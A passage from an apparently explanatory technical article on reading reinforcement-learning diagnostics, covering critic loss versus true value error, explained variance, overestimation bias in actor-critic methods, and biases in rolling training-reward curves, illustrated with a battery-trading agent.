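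They compared several ways of training the critic. Bellman residual minimization adjusts the prediction and the target together to close the gap between them. Fitted Q-evaluation holds the target still during each update and moves only the prediction, as DDPG, TD3 and SAC do. These are the results for HalfCheetah, the running robot:

| Data | Residual minimization: squared Bellman error | Residual minimization: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: squared Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
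|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise (on-policy) | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| Noise 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1,375.71 | 0.13 |
| Noise 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 2,441.75 | 0.12 |
| Noise 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 1,219.08 | 0.18 |
| Noise 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 244.47 | 0.21 |
| Noise 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |

At noise 0.5, residual minimization had a squared Bellman error of 0.09 and a value error of 0.50. Fitted Q-evaluation had a far higher squared Bellman error, 144.04, but half the value error, 0.25. Choosing the critic by lower Bellman error would therefore have given the less accurate value estimates.

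The fitted Q-evaluation columns are more relevant to someone training an ordinary off-policy agent, and they have the same problem. Between noise 0.2 and 0.5, the squared Bellman error fell by 94% while the value error doubled.

Gaps in the data are only part of the explanation. In another test, the researchers trained critics on a single episode of 1,000 steps, so no relevant transition was missing. The ratio of value error to Bellman error still ranged from near its theoretical minimum to near its theoretical maximum.

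Bellman error and value error did correlate strongly when the data came from the policy itself and the critics were trained with the same method. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that such critics have similar biases, so errors cancel to a similar degree in all of them. This gives some support to comparing the Bellman errors of, say, two PPO critics on fresh data from one frozen policy. It gives less support to reading a trend off a training curve, because the policy was fixed in these experiments but changes with every update in a real run.

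### Can a better estimate rescue the Bellman error?

Zitovsky and colleagues think researchers gave up on Bellman errors too early, at least for offline model selection, which means choosing among trained agents using only recorded data. They argue that this happened partly because people measured the raw TD error, which includes a variance term, and mistook it for the Bellman error.

To fix this, they estimate the average target by regression. They set aside a fifth of the recorded episodes and train the candidate critics on the rest. For each candidate, they train a second network on the same data to predict the candidate's target from the state and action. A network that minimises squared error learns the average of its targets, so the noise averages out. Finally, they measure the squared difference between the two networks' predictions on the held-out episodes.

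They tried this on four Atari games, with up to 100 candidates per dataset, and scored the five agents each method ranked highest. A score of 100% means the method picked the best five available, and 0% means it picked the worst five. The regression method averaged 95% on Pong, 81% on Breakout, 69% on Asterix and 65% on Seaquest. Ranking by raw TD error on held-out data averaged 87%, 64%, 60% and 47% on the same games.

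I read these two papers as more compatible than their titles suggest — the disagreement is mostly about conditions.

Noise can't explain the robot results, because those simulators had none. The guarantees that Zitovsky and colleagues prove require data that cover every state and action reasonably well, and the example with the untried 18:00 action lacks such data. Their method also works only if some candidates have a low Bellman error. In a small test problem where every candidate had a high one, the candidate with the lowest Bellman error had a return of 0.185, while another had a return of 0.953.

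The method also takes almost a week per Atari dataset on six high-end GPUs, and it can't currently tune actor-critic agents. For those agents, the logged critic loss is a poor estimate of the Bellman error, which is itself an unreliable guide to the value error.

### Comparing predictions with real returns

PPO's critic can have a low loss and still predict true values poorly, even though its training targets contain more real reward. The usual target is the critic's old prediction plus the GAE advantage. Ilyas and colleagues tested critics trained this way on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, using states and actions held out of training. The relative error was low and stable against the targets, but about 50% against the true values.

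The critic loss can understate a constant error in the critic's predictions. If every prediction is 10 too high in a task without an end, with a discount of 0.99 and $\lambda = 0.95$, the advantage estimates correct only 1.68 of this on average, so the targets are still 8.32 too high. The loss then reflects only the 1.68 gap between predictions and targets. Held-out data don't reveal the rest of the error, because the targets there contain the same offset.

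A critic this inaccurate can still help the actor a lot. When Ilyas and colleagues trained agents without subtracting a critic's predictions from the returns, the reward was almost an order of magnitude worse.

The direct way to measure value error is to return to a state, run the policy from there many times and average the results. This is easy with language models, because a program can restart generation from any partial answer. Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026) did this in *Trust the Critic More*, while training a 4-billion-parameter model to write mathematical proofs. Their critic is the same model, prompted to give an expected score between 0 and 1. They took 256 partial proofs, had the model complete each one 16 times, and compared the critic's prediction with the average score of the 16 completions.

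The mean absolute error was 0.211, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of it is sampling noise, since an average of 16 scores can have a standard error of up to 0.125. But the critic had already passed an accuracy check on each of these problems, so the error across all problems would probably be higher.

Predictions from later in the proof were more accurate. The researchers let each continuation run for 10,000 more tokens, took a new prediction from the critic (or used the real score if the proof had finished), and averaged the 16 results. The error fell to 0.065. This comparison slightly favors the later predictions, because both averages come from the same 16 continuations and share the same random variation. But it makes sense that a critic can judge a proof better when more of it is written, and averaging 16 predictions cancels some of their individual errors.

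Wen and colleagues also keep measuring the critic's accuracy during training. Once the critic is accurate enough on a problem, their method stops most continuations early and relies on the critic's predictions. For a quarter of these problems, however, it still runs every continuation to the end and records how far off the critic was. This gives a running curve of approximate value error, which is much closer to what people hope a critic loss measures.

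Their experiments also show that a low average critic error can be misleading. In one variant, the method relied on the critic for every problem as soon as its average error was low enough. The validation score fell from 13.56% at step 30 to 13.10% at step 40. A comparable run that checked the critic on each problem separately reached 15.33% at step 40, when it was relying on the critic for only 18% of the problems it sampled.

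The battery's owner can't replay 17:00 with 16 different evenings, because each recorded day has only one set of evening prices. But the owner can compare averages over many days. If the critic's midnight predictions average €75 and the discounted returns of the same policy average €60, the predictions are about €15 too high on average. This comparison adds one line to the plot and reveals the constant offset that the critic loss can miss.

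### Explained variance

Most on-policy programs log explained variance next to the critic loss. With $G$ for the returns and $V$ for the predictions, it is

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(G - V)}{\text{Var}(G)}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions account for all the variation in the returns. A critic that predicts the same number everywhere scores 0, and a negative score means the errors vary more than the returns do. Because the formula divides by the variance of the returns, the score, unlike the critic loss, stays the same if returns and errors both grow tenfold.

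Explained variance does not measure whether the critic's predictions are right on average. Suppose the returns are 10, 20 and 30, and the critic predicts 110, 120 and 130. Every gap is −100, so the variance of the gaps is zero and the explained variance is 1, the highest possible score. A critic that predicts 20 each time scores 0, although it is never off by more than 10. A critic that predicts 30, 20 and 10 gets the average right but the order backwards, and scores −3.

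An offset of this kind often does little harm to the PPO actor. At $\lambda = 1$ it shifts every advantage by the same amount, and normalisation subtracts the shift. The offset matters if someone uses the critic's prediction as a forecast in euros.

Programs often compute the score against the critic's training targets. When $\lambda$ is below 1, these targets contain the critic's own predictions, so a high score may partly reflect those predictions being compared with themselves. The highest possible score also depends on the task. If 40% of the variance in the battery's returns comes from unpredictable price movements, a perfect critic scores 0.6.

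*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on explained variance. It reports training a 4-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems with PPO. The targets were the real outcomes, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Explained variance rose from −32 at the start, when the critic's output was essentially random, to about 0.55 after 800 steps.

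They then tested how well the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones. Nine critic checkpoints, from steps 100 to 900, scored answers from ten versions of the policy, with 16,384 answers from each. The measure was the AUC, the probability that a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. Among answers to the same problem, the AUC rose from 0.765 to 0.842. Across the nine checkpoints, it had a correlation of 0.91 with the explained variance logged during training and 0.98 with the explained variance on the test answers.

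This correlation is encouraging for a metric that is so easy to log. But the nine checkpoints come from one run in which both quantities mostly rose, and any two rising curves correlate. The result supports using explained variance to follow one critic's progress, but it is weaker evidence for using it to compare critics from different runs.

The same experiment contains an example of the blind spot. Between steps 200 and 300, the critic got slightly better at ranking the test answers but worse at estimating how likely each was to be correct. Explained variance rose from 0.46 to 0.52, but the share of predictions outside the range from 0 to 1, which can't be probabilities of success, rose from 4% to 56%.

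A critic can also score well overall by making easy distinctions. Given only the first 256 tokens of an answer, the critic from step 800 had an AUC of 0.958 over all problems, but 0.526 among answers to the same problem. It could distinguish hard problems from easy ones, but was barely better than chance at predicting which attempt at a problem would succeed. For the battery, less money remains to be earned at 22:00 than at 08:00, so a critic given only the time of day can explain much of the variance in the remaining return without helping to decide whether to sell.

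### Testing the critic on held-out data

Off-policy critics take many gradient steps on a limited set of old transitions, so they may overfit. One way to check is to measure the validation TD error, which is the critic loss on transitions the critic never trains on.

Li and colleagues (2023) used validation TD error to investigate why SAC often gets worse when it takes more gradient steps per transition. Poor exploration wasn't enough to explain the decline, because performance also fell when the agents trained on recorded data from a successful run. Shuffling those data, so that their distribution no longer drifted over time, didn't prevent the decline either. Validation TD error, however, rose with the number of gradient steps and tended to be high where performance was poor.

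They used several measures to choose among agents trained with 1, 3, 9 and 20 gradient steps per transition, then ranked each choice by its return, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). On a swimming-fish task, agents chosen by validation TD error had an average rank of 1.36, compared with 2.44 for those chosen by training TD error. Over seven tasks, the averages were much closer, at 1.61 and 1.70. The fish result is not typical, because extra gradient steps did the most damage on that task.

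TD error grows with reward, so comparing it between separately trained agents would be unfair. Li and colleagues therefore trained several agents on one shared buffer, each with a different method of limiting overfitting, and usually let the agent with the lowest validation TD error act. Over 13 tasks, this approach had an average rank of 3.15 among seven methods, compared with 3.60 for the best fixed choice. It failed on one task, acrobot-swingup, where it settled on an inferior agent.

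Validation TD error can rise for reasons other than memorisation. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) varied the critic's size and the batch size, which is the number of transitions in each gradient step. Larger batches lowered the training TD error for critics of every size, but in small critics they often left the validation TD error flat or raised it. Memorisation should have affected large critics more, since they can memorise more, but large critics had lower errors on both training and validation data.

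Fu and colleagues attribute the rise in a small critic's validation TD error to its targets. In a small network, the predictions for different situations share most of the same weights, so fitting one set of transitions also changes the predictions for others, and those predictions feed into the next targets. To test this, they trained a second, passive critic to fit the main critic's targets without influencing them. Even a large passive critic had a high validation error when the main critic was small, but a smaller passive critic could fit a large main critic's targets quite well. A larger network or a smaller batch may therefore help if a small critic's validation TD error rises.

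Validation TD error still measures agreement with the critic's own targets, so it can miss a persistent offset, just as the training loss can. The source of the held-out transitions also matters, because if the battery's owner sets aside random hours from the 300 training days, the critic has still trained on the hours on either side of them. Holding out whole days is better, but only the 50 validation days can show whether the critic's predictions carry over to new prices.

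*Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows the limits of such checks on a real robot arm. The policy proposes 16 or 32 short sequences of movements, and the robot carries out the one the critic scores highest. For a task in which the robot puts a marker into a holder, the team used the same AUC measure to test how well the critic's late predictions separated successful episodes from failures. Between 125,000 and 150,000 updates, the AUC rose to 1.000 on training episodes but fell from 0.943 to 0.897 on one held-out set and from 0.910 to 0.862 on another. The confidence intervals overlapped, so the decline could be chance, but the team kept the earlier checkpoint.

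Finding the best critic was harder than spotting a deteriorating one. A critic that can separate good episodes from bad ones may not be able to choose the best of 32 movements in the same situation, and the recordings contain the outcome of only the movement the robot made. Different measures also peaked at different checkpoints. On a second task, threading a nut onto a peg, one offline method estimated success rates from 0.487 to 0.503 for the candidate critics, and the three the team then tried on the robot each succeeded in 36 of 50 attempts. Ankile and colleagues ended up using the offline measures to warn of deterioration and robot trials to measure performance.

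## How the actor exploits the critic's mistakes

An off-policy actor loss falls whenever the critic's predictions for the policy's actions rise, whether or not they are accurate. Suppose that at 03:00 doing nothing is worth €55 to the battery agent over the rest of the day, and buying is worth €40. The critic correctly predicts €55 for doing nothing but predicts €70 for buying, so the actor update moves the policy towards buying. Once it buys, the actor loss for this state has fallen from −55 to −70, while the agent's true expected return has fallen by €15.

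The €70 then affects the target for 02:00, which includes the critic's prediction for whatever the policy would do at 03:00. That target rises by almost €15 when it should have fallen by that much. The critic soon fits the new target and its loss is small again, because the loss measures agreement with the targets and is a poor guide to the value error. Both losses now look healthy even though the agent earns less than before.

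Real experience can correct the mistake. Once the agent buys at 03:00, training on the new transitions lowers the critic's €70 prediction towards €40, provided its predictions for 04:00 are accurate. But each day adds only 24 transitions to a buffer that may hold a million, and meanwhile the actor keeps moving towards other actions that the critic overrates.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

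This can happen even if the critic has no general tendency to overestimate the value of actions. Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly 0, and the critic's estimate of each has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each estimate is right on average, but if the actor picks the action with the highest estimate, that estimate will be too high by about 1.54 on average.

Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces calculations by James Smith and Robert Winkler, who found an average disappointment of 0.56 with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.16 with five. These figures are in standard deviations of the error, so if the standard deviation is €10, the average disappointment with five options is €11.60.

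The critic's estimate for the chosen action is at least as high as its estimate for the truly best action, but the chosen action's true value is no higher than the best action's. The chosen action's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the error on the best action. That error averages zero, so the average overestimate is at least zero.

The bias is smaller when the actions differ in true value. With three actions worth −1, 0 and 1, it falls from 0.85 to 0.22, because the best action usually has the highest estimate. The bias also shrinks when the errors are correlated. If the critic is wrong by the same amount about every action, choosing the highest estimate adds no bias. A network's errors on similar actions are usually correlated, so a continuous range of actions is not like an infinite number of independent draws.

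Repeated updates can turn a small bias into a large one. In a simple example, nothing the battery does during a day earns or loses money, so every true value is zero. Each hour, the policy chooses from ten actions and always takes the one with the highest prediction. The critic fits its targets except for an independent error on each action, with a standard deviation of €1.

In the last hour the target is just the reward, so the predictions average zero. One hour earlier the target includes the highest of the ten last-hour predictions, so the predictions average 0.99 × 1.54 = €1.52. The highest of the ten predictions for that hour averages €3.06, which goes into the targets for the hour before. The bias grows with each earlier hour, and the predictions for midnight average about €31. In a task with no end, they would level off at about €152. The critic loss is only about 1 in every hour,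 because each prediction is still close to its target.

### The evidence from TD3

Researchers have known since the 1990s that Q-learning, which has no actor and takes the action with the highest predicted value, tends to overestimate values. It was less obvious that the same problem would occur with an actor trained by small gradient steps, since the actor never computes a maximum. In the 2018 paper that introduced TD3, Fujimoto and colleagues argued that it does occur with deterministic actors.

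Start from one policy and make two small updates of the same size. One follows the gradient of the critic's predictions and gives the policy $\mu_c$. The other follows the gradient of the true values, which nobody has in practice, and gives $\mu_t$. Averaged over states,

$$Q_{\text{critic}}(s,\mu_c(s)) \;\ge\; Q_{\text{critic}}(s,\mu_t(s)) \;\ge\; Q_{\text{true}}(s,\mu_t(s)) \;\ge\; Q_{\text{true}}(s,\mu_c(s))$$

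The left-hand inequality holds because following the critic's gradient is the best way to raise the critic's predictions. The right-hand one holds because following the gradient of the true values is the best way to raise the true values. The middle one is an assumption that the critic isn't too low on average for $\mu_t$. Together they mean that the critic's predictions for the actor's new actions are, on average, at least as high as the true values. The argument doesn't cover a critic that starts out too low. The bias from a single update may be tiny, but it could build up over many updates.

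To test whether the critic overestimates returns in practice, the researchers trained DDPG on two simulated robots, Hopper and Walker2d, for a million steps. They compared the critic's average prediction over 10,000 states with the average discounted return over 1,000 episodes. Those episodes followed the current policy from states in the replay buffer. The critic's predictions were clearly higher than the actual returns.

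Another of their experiments, on Hopper, suggests that the actor is essential to the problem. They varied how quickly the target networks followed the originals. The critic's predictions settled at similar values at every speed when the policy was fixed, but fast-moving targets made them diverge when the policy was learning from the critic.

### Clipped double Q-learning

An older remedy, Double Q-learning, trains two critics and uses one to choose the action and the other to evaluate it. If their errors are independent, the second critic's estimate of an action that the first overrates is unbiased. Fujimoto and colleagues tried this with two actors and two critics, which reduced the overestimation but didn't remove it. The critics shared a replay buffer and used each other's predictions as targets, so their errors weren't independent.

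Their alternative, clipped double Q-learning, trains both critics on the same target, which contains the lower of the two predictions:

$$y = r + \gamma(1-d)\min_{i=1,2} Q_{\text{targ},i}(s',a')$$

In TD3, $a'$ is the target policy's action plus a little random noise, which reduces the effect of a narrow spike in the critic's predictions on the target. SAC also uses the minimum. When Fujimoto and colleagues removed the minimum from TD3, the average return fell from 4,185 to 850 on the four-legged Ant and from 4,565 to 2,579 on Walker2d. On HalfCheetah it rose slightly, from 9,533 to 9,793.

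The lower of two noisy estimates has a bias of its own. If two critics are right on average, with independent standard normal errors, the lower prediction averages −0.56. Saglam, Duran and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods*, give a general formula. For two critics with the same average error $\epsilon$, the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and a correlation $\rho$ between their errors, it simplifies to

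$$\text{average error of the minimum} = \epsilon - \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\pi}}$$

Taking the minimum of two critics' estimates lowers the value by an amount that depends on how much the critics disagree, which needn't match their bias. Suppose both of the battery's critics are €5 too high on average. If their errors are independent with a standard deviation of €10, the minimum is on average €0.64 too low. If the standard deviation is €20 instead, it is €6.28 too low. With a standard deviation of €10 and a correlation of 0.9, it is still €3.22 too high.

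Saglam and colleagues also compared TD3's predictions with discounted returns over 1,000 episodes. The predictions started too high and later became too low, and on Ant the shortfall kept growing.

Fujimoto and colleagues expected some underestimation and preferred it to overestimation, because the policy avoids actions with low predicted values, so those errors don't spread through the policy update. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also describes underestimation as usually less dangerous, though it may slow improvement. But an agent that avoids an underrated action doesn't collect the data that would correct the estimate.

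In *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Lai and colleagues (2026) compare a familiar action worth 1 with an untried one worth 2. The critic predicts 1.01 and 2.10, and the method subtracts uncertainty penalties of 0.01 and 0.50. They conclude that the penalty reverses the ranking, but the adjusted values are 1.00 and 1.60, so the untried action still ranks higher. A reversal is possible, but the untried action's penalty would have to exceed 1.10.

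In *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) give better evidence that pessimism can hurt performance. They shrank SAC's actor to as little as 1% of its usual number of weights. Performance and the critics' predictions both fell, and they interpreted the lower predictions as underestimation. That inference is weak, because they compared the predictions with the full-sized agent's predictions and not with returns, and a worse policy should have lower values anyway. But when they replaced the minimum of the two critics with the mean or the maximum, the small actors often did much better. On one hopping task, some beat the full-sized actor trained with the minimum.

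### Recent attempts to control the bias

Much of the recent work replaces the fixed minimum with an adjustable amount of pessimism. *Moderate Actor-Critic Methods* (Hwang and Hong, 2025) mixes the ordinary target with a deliberately low estimate of the next state's value, using a weight between 0 and 1. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (Özalp, 2026) uses a single critic that predicts a spread as well as an average, and subtracts a multiple of the spread from the target. It also derives an upper bound on the overestimation that one update can add. The bound is proportional to the variance of the critic's estimates, and it is higher when the actor exploits the critic more fully.

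The right amount of pessimism differs between tasks and changes during training. *Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dorka, Welschehold and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that sets it automatically. The method regularly compares the critic's predictions with the discounted returns of recent episodes, and makes the targets more pessimistic if the predictions are too high and less pessimistic if they are too low.

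*CARE-VI* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) returns to the idea of separating the choice of an action from its evaluation. It uses two critics to select a promising next action and a third to check its value. The check can lower the value but can't raise it above the first two critics' average. When added to SAC, TD3 and the newer TD7, the method had the highest mean return in all 12 combinations of algorithm and task, but it was tested on only four tasks.

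*Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) tested a closer adaptation of Double Q-learning on 57 Atari games. Its agents have no actor, but the results show that reducing a critic's bias doesn't always improve performance. Compared with Double DQN, an earlier method, agents with two critics that shared most of a network overestimated less in 42 games and performed better in 47. Fully separating the two networks reduced overestimation further, often causing underestimation, but the aggregate improvement in score over Double DQN fell from 31% to 23%.

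A critic's errors can also persist when a planner, rather than the policy, collects the data. TD-MPC2 plans a few steps ahead with a learned model and relies on a critic to estimate the return after that. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared TD-MPC2's predicted values with average discounted returns over 100 episodes. The predictions were 15% too high on a simple hopping task, 231% too high for a trotting dog, and 746% and 2,159% too high on two humanoid tasks. The critic predicts the policy's returns, but the planner chooses the actions in the environment. The agent therefore seldom tries the actions that the critic overrates, so the errors remain.

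*Dream-MPC* (2026) reports the opposite error. A TD-MPC2 critic trained without planning was tested on episodes from a much stronger policy. It predicted roughly the same value for all of them, far below their true values, probably because its training data contained no actions that good.

A bad critic can also mislead an on-policy actor, even though the actor doesn't directly maximize the critic's predictions. *Zero Collapse* (2026) examines an agent that learns to place bids and sometimes collapses into bidding too low to win. In one such run, the critic's implied value was about 0 for bids below the winning threshold and about −5 just above it. The true values were positive on both sides and higher just above the threshold. Because the critic's ranking was backwards, its advantages pushed the actor towards losing bids.

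### Comparing predictions with realised returns

Neither loss reveals this kind of failure, but a direct comparison often does. The comparison of average midnight predictions with average returns, described in the previous section, is the simplest version. A fuller one has five steps:

1. Save a checkpoint and freeze the actor and critic.
2. Choose the states. Fujimoto and colleagues drew them from the replay buffer, which requires a simulator that can restart from any state. Nagarajan and colleagues used every state in the completed evaluation episodes.
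3. In each state, let the frozen policy choose an action, and record the critic's prediction for it.
4. Run the policy to the end of the episode and compute the discounted return from that state onwards.
5. Subtract the average return from the average prediction, and plot the gap for successive checkpoints.

If the battery's actor loss falls from −60 to −90 while the gap stays near zero, the policy has probably improved. If the gap grows by €30 as the loss falls, the critic's estimate of the return has risen but the actual return has not.

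A small gap can be noise. If daily returns have a standard deviation of €40, the average over 50 days has a standard error of about €5.70. Using all 24 hours of each day gives 1,200 comparisons, but they share the same 50 days of prices, so their average is much less precise than the average of 1,200 independent comparisons.

The average gap can also hide errors that cancel out, so it helps to plot its spread across states too. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) found that the mean and variance of the gap were both much higher in a failing version of its agent than in the versions that worked. As with PPO, a gap that is the same for every action does little harm to the actor.

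Four mismatches can create a gap when the critic is accurate, or hide one when it isn't.

The most common mistake is comparing the critic's discounted estimate with an undiscounted return. For the steady €60-a-day policy described earlier, a perfect critic with $\gamma = 0.99$ would look €6.40 too low next to the undiscounted return on the reward curve.

Time limits cause errors when a program treats them as terminal states. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 per step forever, so that its true discounted value is 100, but the simulator stops each episode after 1,000 steps. Ten steps before the cutoff, the recorded return is only 9.6, so a perfect critic appears to overestimate by about 90. For such episodes, Nagarajan and colleagues add the critic's discounted prediction for the last state to the return. This puts some of the critic's own error into the comparison, but the added term has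 almost no weight in states far from the cutoff. Marking a time limit as terminal ($d = 1$) in the training code also causes errors, because it trains the critic as if no reward followed.

For SAC, the return has to include the entropy bonus $-\alpha\log\pi(a|s)$ for every action after the first, because the critic's predictions include it. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and an entropy of 1 in every hour, these bonuses add about €10 to a correct midnight prediction. The policy should also sample its actions in this test, even if the validation runs use the mean action, because the critic's predictions are for the stochastic policy.

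Finally, the returns must be computed from rewards on the same scale the critic was trained on. Atari agents usually train on rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, so Nagarajan and colleagues also clip the rewards when they compute returns. If a program divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread, saving that estimate with each checkpoint lets the owner apply the same scaling to the returns. The critic can take a while to adjust to a large change of scale, so the actor may not have caused a gap that appears just after one.

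## What the rolling training reward measures

The rolling training reward averages returns the agent actually earned, so the critic's mistakes can't inflate it, even though they can lower an off-policy actor loss. Those returns come from a series of older policies that were still exploring, on whatever scenarios the training program supplied.

### A moving average over several policies

Each point on the curve is the mean undiscounted return of the most recent episodes (100 by default in Stable-Baselines3). The forum thread *Constant episode_reward_mean over training, even setting horizon parameter* describes the same calculation in RLlib, another popular library. The mean excludes unfinished episodes, so the plotted value doesn't change until another episode ends.

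The number of policies that contribute to each point depends on how often the agent updates. In the sample PPO log from Stable-Baselines3, 19 iterations took 77,824 steps, or 4,096 steps each, and episodes lasted 200 steps. Each policy therefore ran for about 20 episodes, and the logged mean return covers about five policies. If a SAC agent updated after every hour of battery trading, its mean return would cover 2,400 policies, 24 for each day.

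When successive policies share an episode, each one starts from the state the previous one left. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) analyses this for large parallel simulations, where short batches often start partway through an episode. The return in such a batch can differ from what the current policy would get if it ran the whole episode, because older policies led to the starting states. For example, if an older policy has emptied the battery by 17:00, a better policy that takes over then has nothing to sell in the evening.

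The window also delays the curve. Suppose one update raises the battery agent's true return from €60 to €100 a day. After 50 more episodes, half the window still predates the update, so the curve shows €80, and it takes another 50 episodes to reach €100. Likewise, if the return falls from €100 to €20, the curve still shows €60 after 50 episodes. If the agent improves steadily by €0.20 per episode, the curve stays about €10 below the true return. The window flattens short peaks, so 20 episodes at €100 in the middle of a long stretch at €60 raise the curve to €68 at most.

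A shorter window reduces the delay but adds noise. If daily returns have a standard deviation of €40, a mean over 100 episodes has a standard error of €4 and lags by about 50 episodes. With 25 episodes, the lag falls to about 12, but the standard error rises to €8. Neighboring points share most of their episodes, so the curve looks smoother than these errors suggest, and a drift of €5 can easily be due to chance. If training goes through the days in calendar order, the curve also reflects seasonal changes.

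Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how accurate such averages are. They trained PPO agents on seven simulated control tasks and estimated each policy's true return by running it from 500 fixed starting states. Averages over recent training episodes were much less accurate than averages over even very few separate evaluation episodes. The training curves were too smooth and rose too steadily, and real drops in performance appeared late or looked smaller than they were. On some tasks, including a lunar lander, averaging over a longer window increased the error.

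### Two biases in opposite directions

The Stable-Baselines3 documentation describes the training curve as a good proxy that underestimates the agent's true performance, because most algorithms add exploration noise during training. Suppose exploration makes the battery agent choose a worse action in 5% of hours, losing €5 each time on average. Exploration then costs 0.05 × 24 × €5 = €6 a day, so the curve is lower by that amount than what the same policy would earn without exploring.

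In DDPG and TD3, this gap lasts as long as the added noise. In PPO it usually shrinks, because the policy becomes less random as it trains. Part of the rise in a PPO reward curve can therefore come from reduced exploration, even if the most likely action in every state stays the same.

Turning exploration off doesn't always raise the return. The 17:00 policy from the section on actor loss earns €60 on average when it samples its actions, but would earn €59 if it took its most likely action, selling. If the deployed agent will also sample its actions, as language models often do, the randomness in training doesn't bias the reward.

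The sample log shows an evaluation reward of −157 and a training reward of −227. Some of that gap may come from exploration, and some may arise because the rolling average includes episodes from earlier versions of the policy. Chance also matters if the evaluation used only a few episodes.

Echevarrieta and colleagues point to a possible bias in the other direction. Training uses the same episodes to update the policy and to estimate its return, so the estimate may be too high for the updated policy.

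Ying, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *On the Reuse Bias in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, prove a result of this kind for importance sampling, a method that estimates a new policy's return from old episodes. It gives more weight to episodes that the new policy is more likely to produce. Suppose the battery agent chooses between two plans for the day with equal probability, and both are worth €60 on average. It tries each once, and by luck the first earns €80 and the second €40. An update then raises the probability of the first plan to 0.9. The importance-sampling estimate for the new policy is

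$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{0.9}{0.5}\times 80 + \frac{0.1}{0.5}\times 40\right) = 76$$

but the new policy's true return is still €60. The update favored the lucky plan, and the estimate counts the luck again. Ying and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, even one small gradient step makes this estimate too high on average.

The rolling training reward doesn't reweight anything, so here it would correctly be €60. Each episode ended before the agent learned from it, so its return is a fair sample of the policy that played it. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to the curve. The experiments by Echevarrieta and colleagues don't isolate the effect of reuse, since the window's delay alone could produce smooth, delayed curves.

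The curve can still overstate the current policy's performance in two common situations. One is a recent decline, because the window includes episodes from earlier, better policies. The other is training on a limited set of scenarios. An agent that has traded the same 300 days many times may have adapted to those particular prices, so its reward on them may be higher than it would be on new days.

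The rolling training reward probably understates deployed performance early in a run, when the agent explores a lot and improves quickly. It probably also does so in tasks such as balancing, where a small random push can end the episode, and when a simulator generates a new scenario for every episode. It is more likely to overstate performance late in a run, after the agent has trained many times on a few scenarios and its policy has become nearly deterministic.

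The battery's owner can measure these effects by freezing a checkpoint and running it in three ways. The results might look like this:

| Measurement | Mean return per day |
|---|---|
| Rolling training reward | €62 |
| Frozen policy, training days, exploration on | €68 |
| Frozen policy, training days, exploration off | €74 |
| Frozen policy, validation days, exploration off | €58 |

The window's delay lowers the curve by €6, and exploration lowers it by another €6. The policy earns €16 less on days it hasn't trained on, though with only 50 validation days the standard error of that difference is about €6. The first and last rows differ by only €4 because delay and exploration hide €12 of the €16 drop, so comparing just those two rows makes the agent seem to generalise better than it does.

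### What moves the curve without a change in skill

The logged reward may not be the reward the owner cares about. Programs often add wrappers, layers of code that change what passes between the environment and the agent, and these can change the reward before it is logged. One kind divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread. If the battery's daily return rises from €60 to €120 while the estimate rises from 20 to 40, the scaled return is 3 both times and the curve is flat. Another kind ends episodes early, for instance when a game character loses a life, so one game becomes several short episodes with smaller returns.

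In Stable-Baselines3, a wrapper called Monitor records the returns from whatever the layers beneath it pass on. Stable-Baselines3's *Evaluation Helper* recommends applying Monitor before any other wrapper, so that it records the original rewards and episode lengths. The evaluation routine is also limited to what the layers beneath it pass on, so a missing Monitor can distort both the training and validation curves.

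Shaping terms are extra rewards for intermediate progress. If the owner adds a €0.50 bonus for every hour in which the battery is at least half full, the curve can rise by up to €12 without any extra trading profit. If the program gradually removes the bonus, the curve can fall while profit grows.

Many programs also change the difficulty of tasks during a run. A curriculum starts with easy tasks and moves on to harder ones. If an agent solves 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, its success rate drops by 60 percentage points at the switch. *MTSQL-R1* (2025) used a curriculum with three levels of difficulty to train language models to write database queries. Reward rose rapidly on the easy and medium levels, but as the problems got harder, successes became rarer and progress levelled off.

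The mix can shift within a single batch, too. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) is a method for language models that draws more answers for some prompts than for others. Let $N_x$ be the number of answers to prompt $x$ and $r_x$ their mean reward. The mean over all answers, $r_{\text{batch}}$, differs from the mean over prompts, $r_{\text{prompt}}$, by

$$r_{\text{batch}} - r_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{total}}}\sum_x (N_x - \bar N)(r_x - r_{\text{prompt}})$$

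Suppose the model solves one prompt 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. With ten answers to each, the mean reward over prompts and the mean over answers are both 0.5. With 2 answers to the easy prompt and 18 to the hard one, the mean over prompts is still 0.5, but the mean over answers is 0.18. In one experiment with *Reinforce-Ada*, two sampling strategies had similar rewards per prompt, but the batch reward eventually fell under the more aggressive one because hard prompts had come to make up most of the batch.

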